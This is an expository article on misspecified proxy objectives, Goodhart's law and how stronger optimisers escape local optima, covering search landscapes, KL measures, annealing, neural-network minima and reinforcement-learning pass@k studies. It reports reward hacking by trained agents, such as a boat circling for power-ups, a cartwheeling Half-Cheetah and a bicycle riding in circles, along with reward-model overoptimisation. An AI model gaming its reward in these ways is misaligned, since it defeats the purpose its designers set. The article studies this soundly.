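# Optimisation strength and misspecified objectives: local and global optima

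## Two objectives and two kinds of optimum

Optimisation means selecting the best option from a set, as judged by a numerical score. An optimiser is any procedure that does this, such as a route planner looking for the shortest tour of a list of cities, a program varying the shape of a wing, or the training of a neural network, which adjusts millions of numbers to raise a score. Somebody has to choose the score, though textbooks usually take it as given, and the score that people can write down or measure is often only a stand-in for what they want.

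A strong optimiser is more likely than a weak one to find options with very high scores. Whether this leaves the people who chose the score better off depends on how the score relates to their wishes at the options the optimiser reaches.

### The proxy and the true objective

The true objective is what the designers want, which they can seldom write down or measure in full. The proxy is the objective they give the optimiser, whether they write it by hand or train a model to supply it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose driving score would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and much else against each other. They conclude that proxies for complex tasks are nearly always misspecified, which here means that the proxy ranks at least some options differently from the true objective.

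Some misspecification is harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom only, the proxy ignores the kitchen, yet it never puts a worse plan strictly above a better one. If the owner rewards it for the attic alone, then cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values those plans at 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true objective "hackable" when at least one pair of policies comes out in opposite order like this. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

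A score also has to be a reasonable stand-in for the true objective to count as a proxy. Maximising the negative of the true objective would make things worse too, but nobody would choose that score by mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to correlate with the true objective over the situations produced by a "base policy", which is some ordinary way of behaving. In their traffic simulation, the true objective is a short total commute and the proxy is average vehicle speed. Under typical human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that brings the true objective below the level the base policy achieves. The term is also used more loosely for scoring highly on a proxy by means that defeat its purpose, as when a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of racing.

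These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Several mechanisms can produce this effect.

### Search spaces, neighbours and basins

The terms "local optimum" and "global optimum" come from the study of search landscapes. In *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*, Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel (2025) build a landscape from a search space X (the set of all candidate options), a function that scores each option, and a neighbourhood N(x) (the set of options the search can reach from x in one step). Two binary strings are commonly treated as neighbours when they differ in one digit, so a string of 18 digits has 18 neighbours in a space of 262,144 strings.

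Write P(x) for the proxy score of option x and V(x) for its true value, with higher numbers better in both. Then:

- a global optimum of the proxy is an option g with P(g) ≥ P(x) for every x in X;
- a local optimum is an option m with P(m) ≥ P(x) for every x in N(m).

Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel write the same conditions for minimisation, with the signs reversed. Definitions differ in how they treat ties. In *The Connectivity of NK Landscapes' Basins*, Verel, Ochoa and Tomassini (2008) require a local optimum to score strictly higher than all its neighbours, which excludes options on a flat stretch of equal scores. Under the weaker condition used here, such options can qualify, and every global optimum is also a local one.

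Which options are local optima depends on the neighbourhood the algorithm uses, whereas the global optimum depends only on the scores and the search space. Changing the search can therefore remove a local optimum without changing the objective.

The simplest local search is hill climbing. In the version that Verel and colleagues use, the climber compares all the neighbours of its current option, moves to the best one if that raises the score, and otherwise stops. The basin of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which the climber ends at that optimum. *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) states the definition for local search in general. Two climbers with different rules for picking a neighbour can divide the same landscape into different basins.

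### Nine options in a row

In this small example, nine options form a row, and each option's neighbours are those directly beside it. The table gives their proxy scores and two alternative sets of true values.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| True value, matching | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
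| True value, diverging | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −8 | −5 |

A hill climber that starts at position 0 moves to position 1 and then position 2, where it stops with a score of 5 because both neighbours score less. Position 2 is a local optimum, and its basin is positions 0 to 4. The global optimum is position 7, with a score of 9 and a basin of positions 5 to 8. Both neighbours of position 4 improve on it, and the climber goes left because the left neighbour scores 4 and the right scores 3. A climber that took the first improvement it found might go right and end at position 7.

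A search of the whole row finds position 7 from any start. A climber that can jump up to four places does too, because it can jump from position 2 to position 6, which has a score of 6, and continue from there. If it could jump at most three places, it would still get stuck at position 2.

This wider search raises the true value from 5 to 9 if the true values match the scores, but lowers it from 5 to −8 if they diverge. The optimiser uses the same scores and takes the same steps in both cases, so its operation can't show which case holds. A designer who checked only positions 0 to 4 couldn't tell either, because the proxy and the diverging true values agree perfectly there, with a correlation of 1. Over the whole row, the correlation is about −0.73.

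The outcome of a wider search thus depends on the true values of the option where the weak search stops and the option the strong search finds. An option counts as good here if its true value is above 1, the true value at the climber's starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise use the behaviour before optimisation as the threshold. This gives four cases. The upper two rows below come from the example, and the lower two use an invented true value of −4 for position 2.

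| Proxy's local optimum (position 2) | Proxy's global optimum (position 7) | True values | Effect of the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 5 and 9 | Gains 4 |
| Good | Bad | 5 and −8 | Loses 13 |
| Bad | Good | −4 and 9 | Gains 13 |
| Bad | Bad | −4 and −8 | Loses 4 |

The labels determine whether a wider search helps or hurts only when they differ, and they never determine by how much. If both optima are good, with true values of 5 for the local one and 3 for the global one, the wider search causes a mild loss. If both are bad, with values of −8 and −4, it brings a mild gain. People who hope that a better optimiser will fix a bad result usually have in mind a bad local optimum and a good global one. But from outside, a weak search that has stopped early looks much the same as a search that has found exactly what a bad proxy rewards.

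### Measures of optimisation strength

Optimisation strength here means how far a process can raise the proxy. Researchers gauge it by the number of samples, search budget, training steps, model size or distance from the starting behaviour, and these measures can disagree. For example, the hill climber at position 2 could run for a million more steps without raising the proxy.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a more general measure, the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* expresses this fraction as a negative logarithm, in bits, so reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits. In the row of nine, four options score at least 5, so reaching position 2 takes log₂(9/4), or about 1.2 bits, and reaching position 7 takes about 3.2 bits. The result depends on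 which ranking is used. Position 7 is the worst option by the diverging true values, so reaching it counts as 0 bits under that ranking.

Work on language models mostly uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If π₀(x) is the probability that a model produces output x before optimisation and π(x) the probability afterwards, then

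KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)],

which is zero when nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* separates two quantities: the expected true objective shows how well the optimisation went, and the KL divergence shows how much of it there was. If one draws samples until one of them falls in some target set, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that set's original probability. When all outcomes start out equally likely, this is Yudkowsky's count in a different unit.

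Best-of-n sampling is the easiest method to analyse. One draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy is usually a reward model, a neural network trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. The standard expression for the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can calculate the divergence of best-of-n sampling from single draws by replacing each output's score with its rank among all possible outputs, expressed as a number u between 0 and 1. Single draws are spread evenly over that interval, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under this density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, so the last sixtyfold increase in samples adds only about 4 nats.

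For a model with finitely many outputs, the expression is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Many papers had treated it as exact in general. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as the number of samples increases. Once the best output appears in nearly every batch, drawing more samples has almost no effect. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the expression is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the expression is exact when there are infinitely many possible outputs, no two have the same score, and the distribution of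 scores is continuous and strictly increasing.

When each draw is equally likely to land on any of the nine positions in the row, best-of-16 selects position 7 about 85% of the time. The actual KL divergence is about 1.7 nats, slightly under the 1.8 given by the expression. If true values match the scores, the average true value rises from 4.4 for a single draw to 8.7. If they differ from the scores, it falls from −0.1 to −7.5 at the same KL divergence.

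KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different optimisation algorithms, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it for this, though it gives clean trends for any one method. They found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn a higher score, uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. A model can drift in ways that raise the divergence without changing the proxy score, and a small, well-aimed change can raise the score with little divergence.

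Measuring the true objective is harder, since human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, a fixed model that stands in for the true objective, and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They could then score any output on both objectives. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective, or the gold score, falls.

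### The hopeful argument

The case for trusting strong optimisers with imperfect objectives has three premises.

1. Stronger optimisers escape local optima.
2. They therefore find the global optimum of the proxy.
3. The global optimum of the proxy is good by the true objective.

If all three claims hold, a poor result from a weak optimiser is a reason to build a stronger one. The claims about escaping and about finding the global optimum concern only the search and the proxy. Escaping does not guarantee finding the global optimum, because a search that leaves one local optimum may settle in another, and a large landscape can have thousands. The claim that the global optimum is good depends on how the proxy relates to the true objective, so improving the search cannot provide evidence for it. In the row of nine, the wide search escapes position 2 and finds position 7 under both sets of true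 values, but the case for building a stronger optimiser holds under only one of them.

A defender of the argument could fairly reply that the example is contrived, since its diverging values fall just where the scores rise. The example proves that the combination is possible but does not show how common it is. That frequency depends on how real proxies behave at their highest scores, which usually lie in a region the designers had little experience of when they chose the proxy.

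An optimiser can also do damage without reaching the global optimum. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards higher proxy scores, even if it never reaches a local or global optimum. A climber that starts at position 5 of the diverging row moves to 6 and then 7, and each step raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. Reinforcement learning often settles on policies well short of the best available, so a better optimiser can change behaviour abruptly under the same objective. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated running task, where better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that outscored earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

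## How optimisers get past local optima, and when they do not

Mathematicians can test the first two premises of the hopeful argument, about escaping local optima and finding the global one, without knowing the true objective. Much of their work minimises a loss, so it deals with local minima instead of local maxima.

### Convex problems

Some problems have no bad local optima to escape. A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In symbols, for any options x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

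f((1 − t)x + ty) ≤ (1 − t)f(x) + tf(y).

The set of options must also contain the whole line between any two of its members.

Every local minimum of such a function is global. Suppose that x is a local minimum and that some option y, perhaps far away, has a lower value. Rearranging the inequality gives

f(x + t(y − x)) ≤ f(x) − t[f(x) − f(y)],

and the right-hand side is below f(x) for every t above 0. By making t small, we find lower points as close to x as we like, so x cannot be a local minimum.

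Fitting a straight line to data by least squares is a convex problem. A simple downhill search may be slow, but it can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one, so a better optimiser saves time without finding a better answer. The row of nine options is not convex, even with the signs of its scores reversed. Its scores dip to 2 between positions 2 and 7, while the straight line joining the scores at those positions, 5 and 9, never goes below 5.

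### Random restarts

The simplest remedy for a bad local optimum is to run the hill climber from many random starting points and keep the best result. If the basin of the global optimum contains a fraction p of the starting points, k independent starts find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In the row of nine, the basin of position 7 contains four of the nine positions, so five starts find it about 95% of the time. If p is 0.001, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 starts.

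Basins can shrink quickly as a problem grows. Suppose an option now consists of ten separate rows of nine, the score is the sum of the ten row scores, and each step moves one place in one row. The climber finds the global optimum only if it starts in the right basin of every row, which has a probability of (4/9)¹⁰, or about 0.0003. Reaching 95% confidence therefore takes about 10,000 starts. With twenty rows, it takes about 33 million. Someone who knew that the score was a sum could solve the twenty rows one at a time, with eleven starts for each.

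Nobody running the search knows p. A thousand starts that all end at the same optimum are weak evidence that nothing better exists, because they would miss a basin that each start has a 0.001 chance of landing in about 37% of the time.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing gets out of local optima by sometimes accepting a worse option. At each step, the search proposes a random neighbour and moves there if the score is at least as good. If the score is worse by D, it moves with probability exp(−D/T), where T is a "temperature" that the designer lowers over time.

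To get from position 2 to position 7 in the row of nine, the search has to accept a drop of 1 at position 3 and then a drop of 2 at position 4. The chance of accepting both is exp(−1/T) × exp(−2/T) = exp(−3/T), so it depends on the total drop of 3.

A high temperature makes this crossing easy, but it also lets the search leave position 7 after finding it. If the search proposes left and right equally often and the temperature stays fixed, the long-run share of time it spends at each position is proportional to exp(P/T), where P is the position's score and T is the temperature. A good schedule therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it slowly.

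Bruce Hajek worked out in 1988 how slowly simulated annealing has to cool. The depth of a local optimum is how far the score must fall before the search can reach something better, and d is the greatest depth of any local optimum that isn't global. If Tₖ is the temperature at step k, the search ends at a global optimum with a probability approaching 1 exactly when the sum of exp(−d/Tₖ) over all steps is infinite. For schedules of the form Tₖ = c/log(k + 1), this means c must be at least d.

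In the row of nine, d is 3. With c = 3, the term for step k is 1/(k + 1), and the sum of these terms grows without limit. With c = 2, the term is (k + 1)^(−1.5), which has a finite sum, so the search may stay at position 2 forever. The table shows how many steps the schedule with c = 3 takes.

| Temperature | Chance of accepting both drops | Long-run share of time at position 7 | Steps before the schedule gets this cool |
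|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 36% | about 2 |
| 1 | 5% | 82% | about 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 98% | about 400 |
| 0.3 | 0.005% | 99.9% | about 22,000 |

Checking all nine options would be far quicker. Practitioners usually cool much faster than Hajek's condition allows, giving up the guarantee to get a good answer in reasonable time.

### The cost of a guarantee

Any method that promises to find the global optimum of every problem in a broad class faces a similar bill. Suppose the options fill a cube with d dimensions and sides of length 1, and that the difference in score between two options is never more than their largest difference in any one coordinate. Cut each side into ten parts, which makes 10ᵈ small cubes. The score might be zero everywhere except for a peak of height 0.05 in the middle of one small cube. A check inside one small cube reveals nothing about the others, so a search that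 must always find the peak may have to look in all of them. That means 1,000 checks in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten. Choosing the cubes at random doesn't help much, since an even chance of success still means looking in half of them. (If the isolated peak is an error in the proxy, missing it may be a blessing.)

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. It shows that, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of options, all search methods that never check an option twice perform equally well for the same number of checks. For example, there are 362,880 ways to shuffle the nine scores in the row. Averaged over all of them, any such method has an m/9 chance of finding the best option within m checks, whether it climbs hills or picks at random.

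The theorem implies that a search method can beat random picking only by exploiting some regularity in the scores. Some methods can still be better than others on the problems people care about, because the theorem averages over score assignments that nearly all look like noise, with no relation between neighbours. In wing design, by contrast, a slightly different wing usually has a slightly different drag. A larger search can also still beat a smaller one, because m/9 rises with m.

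Simple local methods routinely train neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training would be infeasible if these networks' landscapes resembled the worst case, so the landscapes must have some helpful structure.

### Saddle points in neural networks

Training a neural network usually means lowering a loss, a number that measures the network's errors on a set of training examples. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss at the current weights and takes a small step downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a few examples at a time.

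Gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero, which may be at a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For example, f(x, y) = x² − y² has a saddle at (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. A search that starts with y exactly 0 converges to the saddle. If y starts at one millionth, it grows past 1 in 76 steps, and the search moves away from the saddle.

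*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends this reasoning to smooth functions in general. A saddle is "strict" if the function curves downwards in at least one direction. The starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle form a set of measure zero, so a random start almost never leads there. *Distributed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (2020) gives the dimension of this set as d − q, where d is the number of dimensions of the loss and q is the number along which it curves downwards at the saddle. In the example, the set is the line y = 0. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the measure-zero result to several other methods that use only slopes, such as mirror descent.

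Gradient descent can take too long to leave a saddle point, even if it eventually does. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017), Chi Jin and colleagues showed that adding small random nudges fixes this. The number of steps then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of dimensions. This is much slower growth than 10ᵈ checks, but the guarantee is weaker, since the search may still end at a local minimum that isn't global.

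### Spurious minima and wider networks

Even very simple neural networks can have such "spurious" minima. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained one small network to match the outputs of another of the same form, so a perfect match, with zero loss, was always possible. Each network added up the outputs of k ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They ran gradient descent until it got stuck at a loss well above zero, then used exact computer arithmetic to prove that a true local minimum lay within a tiny distance. They found such minima for every k from 6 to 20. Across 1,000 random starts for each k, gradient descent often got trapped, and more often as k grew.

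When the second network had one more neuron than it needed, gradient descent got trapped much less often, and with two or more extra neurons it never got trapped in the trials. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of this effect. It proves that, for several symmetric families of spurious minima, adding a few neurons, sometimes just one, turns the minimum into a saddle. The extra weights provide a downhill direction that the smaller network lacked, much as a longer jump let the climber leave position 2 in the row of nine.

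Large networks can still have bad minima. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) constructs one for a ReLU network of any width. Every neuron outputs zero on at least half of the training examples, so those examples provide no slope to follow. The network already fits the rest well enough that they provide no slope either. In another example from the paper, SGD very probably ends at a bad local minimum when the network is small and at a global one when it is large. The wide network still has bad minima, but training from a random start rarely reaches them.

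In 2018, two groups, one including Simon Du and the other Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, proved that gradient descent from a random start reaches zero training loss if the network is wide enough. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data. Over such short distances the network's output is almost a linear function of its weights, and the squared error of a linear function is convex, so the search behaves nearly as it would on a convex problem. In the first result by Du and colleagues, for two-layer networks, the required number of neurons grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples, which for 1,000 examples is 10¹⁸ before any other factors. Networks in real use often reach nearly zero training loss too, but they are far narrower than these proofs require.

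### Good and bad global minima

A large network can reach zero training loss in many different ways, and some of the resulting networks perform badly on new data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such networks on purpose. They trained image classifiers to memorise randomly labelled copies of the training images, then switched to the correct labels and continued with plain SGD.

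On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network called ResNet18 reached 100% accuracy on the training images from this bad start, as it did from an ordinary random one. Its accuracy on new images was 56.0% after the bad start and 84.8% after the ordinary one. The weights moved a relative distance of about 0.2 from the bad start, compared with 0.95 from the ordinary one, so SGD had stopped at a perfect fit to the training images close to where it began.

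Three common additions to training recovered most of the score lost to a bad start. Training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images raised the score from 56.0% to 89.4%, a penalty on large weights raised it to 83.2%, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, to 89.0%. The image copies and the penalty together raised it to 94.2%, close to the 94.7% they reached from a random start. Momentum changes only the search, while the other two change the objective, so either kind of change can lead to a better minimum.

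Nobody would train on random labels by accident, and Liu and colleagues note that SGD seems to avoid such poor solutions in practice. But their result shows that a proxy can have more than one global optimum, a possibility missing from the hopeful argument. Training accuracy is a proxy for accuracy on new data, and two of their networks tied for the best possible training accuracy but differed by almost 29 points in accuracy on new data. A stronger optimiser of training accuracy alone would not favour either network.

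### Reinforcement learning and untried behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the optimiser learns only from what the agent tries, so an agent can get stuck because it never tries the better behaviour. For example, an agent in a twenty-step corridor might earn 1 for turning back at the entrance, 10 for walking to the far end, and nothing for giving up partway. At first, it chooses randomly at each step whether to walk on or give up. After the first step, it reaches the far end about once in 524,000 attempts, so taking that step earns about 0.00002 on average, compared with 1 for turning back. Training therefore makes turning back more likely and the reward of 10 even rarer, so longer training makes escape less likely.

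Policy-gradient methods work this way, making actions more likely when they led to more reward than usual. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that they can reach the global optimum when there are finitely many states and the gradients are exact, provided that training covers the states that matter. It measures coverage with a "distribution mismatch coefficient", which is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there.

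If training always starts at the corridor's entrance, the coefficient is infinite, because the best policy visits places where training never starts. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that the coefficient is finite only if the starting points include every state in the target distribution, and that it is at most the number of states when all states are equally likely starting points. In the corridor, one run in twenty would then start at each of the twenty places. Some runs would begin a single step from the far end, where the agent soon collects the 10. Once it reliably takes the last step, the step before it becomes worth taking too, and so on back to the entrance.

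This resembles random restarts, except that the agent restarts from points within the task. It works well in a simulator that can put the agent anywhere, but a robot or a language model often has to start from the beginning. Designers can also add rewards along the way to guide the search, but this changes the objective.

### Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their base models

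Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether language models suffer from the same trap. Developers often train them on mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to each problem, an automatic checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In the widely used GRPO method, the credit for a solution is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every solution in the group fails, all the rewards equal the average, so all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all eight solutions in a group of eight will fail about 99%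 of the time.

The dispute depends on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for random restarts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k shows which problems a model can solve given many attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better at pass@1, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a training run they carried out themselves, pass@1 on the training problems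 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. But a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model stayed above its base model at every k tested.

With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

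*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that average accuracy can rise while coverage falls if training pushes success rates apart. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 99% and 0.01%. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from about 26% to 50%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 96% to 51%. The trained model is therefore a stronger optimiser of the checker's score when it gets one attempt per problem, but a weaker one when it gets 256.

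Some of the reported crossings may be artefacts. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) re-tested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one crossing had statistical support, which was narrow and disappeared after a correction for testing many models. The length limit distorts the comparison because base models tend to write longer answers and reach the limit more often. On a cleaner set of 1,060 competition problems with a generous limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models did fall behind their base model, somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

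Where the loss was real, it came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The trained model failed in this way on about 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, giving the same wrong answer again and again. It still failed on most of these when Chen Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution. This looks like the corridor agent that has learned to turn back. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains the cause using a simplified model, in which training settles on a common wrong answer before any sample contains the rare correct one.

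Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what follows from it. If a model solves a problem in even one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 1, so further training on that problem can hardly raise it but can still narrow the model's range of answers. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass over the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the fall in the average hid these gains. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

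*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a heavily trained model, ProRL v2, with its base model on about 3,400 questions, allowing up to thousands of attempts at each. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Much of the benefit of training was in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL solved 96% of questions at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

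*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) found a similar balance in twenty released models whose base models already wrote out long chains of reasoning. When the limit on answer length was tight, 82% of the change in accuracy came from whether the model finished within it. When the limit was long enough, the trained models gained mostly by being right more often on problems the base model could also solve. Problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new after further sampling and reading.

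A few changed choices can account for much of such a gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's next word or word fragment wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of the text and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, this mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, though the mixture requires running both models at every step.

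Findings for longer tasks are similar. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports on Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model trained further on 1,700 tasks. Before this training, the model's median failed attempt on one of the benchmarks already passed 86% of the target tests. The training mainly taught the model to finish the work, for example by keeping track of requirements and testing more widely, and added little programming knowledge.

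Part of the disagreement is about what should count as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so strictly the base model can produce any solution. Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's reach relative to a number of attempts. A solution that would take the base model a billion attempts is new in practice, and training that brings it within reach has escaped a local optimum in the sense that matters here.

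Researchers have helped models escape local optima by training them on worked solutions. Cai and colleagues chose problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on about twenty solutions from a teacher, and then continued with reinforcement learning, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) ended an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models, compared with 0.5 points below after ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the teacher's solutions added outside information, the result is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can find by itself.

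In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model without a teacher to solve a family of programming puzzles in a language they had invented. At first the model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward failed because there were no successes to reinforce. Giving partial credit for each test a program passed also stalled when used alone, with almost no complete solutions. They therefore started with partial credit and then switched back to pass or fail. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but then it found the key strategy and soon solved nearly all of them. In other tests, their trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks but still did poorly when a task needed a different kind of solution.

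## Objectives changed to make the search easier

Sun and colleagues used partial credit only to get training started, then went back to rewarding complete solutions. Many designers leave such help in place. The optimiser then works on an objective they chose partly because it made the search easier, and the solution that scores highest on it may not be what anybody wanted.

### Deceptive objectives

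A search can need help even when the best point of its objective is exactly right. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the objective is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

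They tested this idea with a simulated robot in two mazes. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a population of these networks and bred from the ones with the highest scores. In the ordinary version, the score was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal when time ran out. A robot that finished within five units of the goal had solved the maze, so every success outscored every failure. But both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder one the search had to pass through much lower scores before reaching the goal.

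A second version, called novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. Each robot's score was the average distance from its finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, drawn from the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. A third version assigned scores at random. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Score based on | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
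|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random numbers | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for being close to the goal worked no better than giving them random scores. Novelty search got robots closer to the goal than a search for closeness did, so it was the stronger optimiser of closeness. This fits the hopeful argument, in which a better search finds a good global optimum instead of a bad local one.

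Novelty search depends on how novelty is measured and how many outcomes are possible. Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by where a robot finished, which suits a maze. When they used only the finishing point's distance from the goal, so that all points equally far away counted as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The outer walls also helped by limiting where a robot could end up. With two of them removed, robots could keep finding new spots in the empty space outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than ordinary search.

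Novelty search also worked on a simulated two-legged robot, which walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres after a search that rewarded distance. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with gaits of fewer than four steps. But novelty search does not refine a solution once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest improving its best results with an ordinary objective afterwards.

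### The circling bicycle

A more common remedy, called reward shaping, is to keep the goal and add rewards along the way. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a reward matching the real task is often 1 for success and 0 for anything else, which is hard to learn from. Experts therefore tend to replace it with more frequent rewards found by trial and error.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising retreat, the agent learned to ride in circles.

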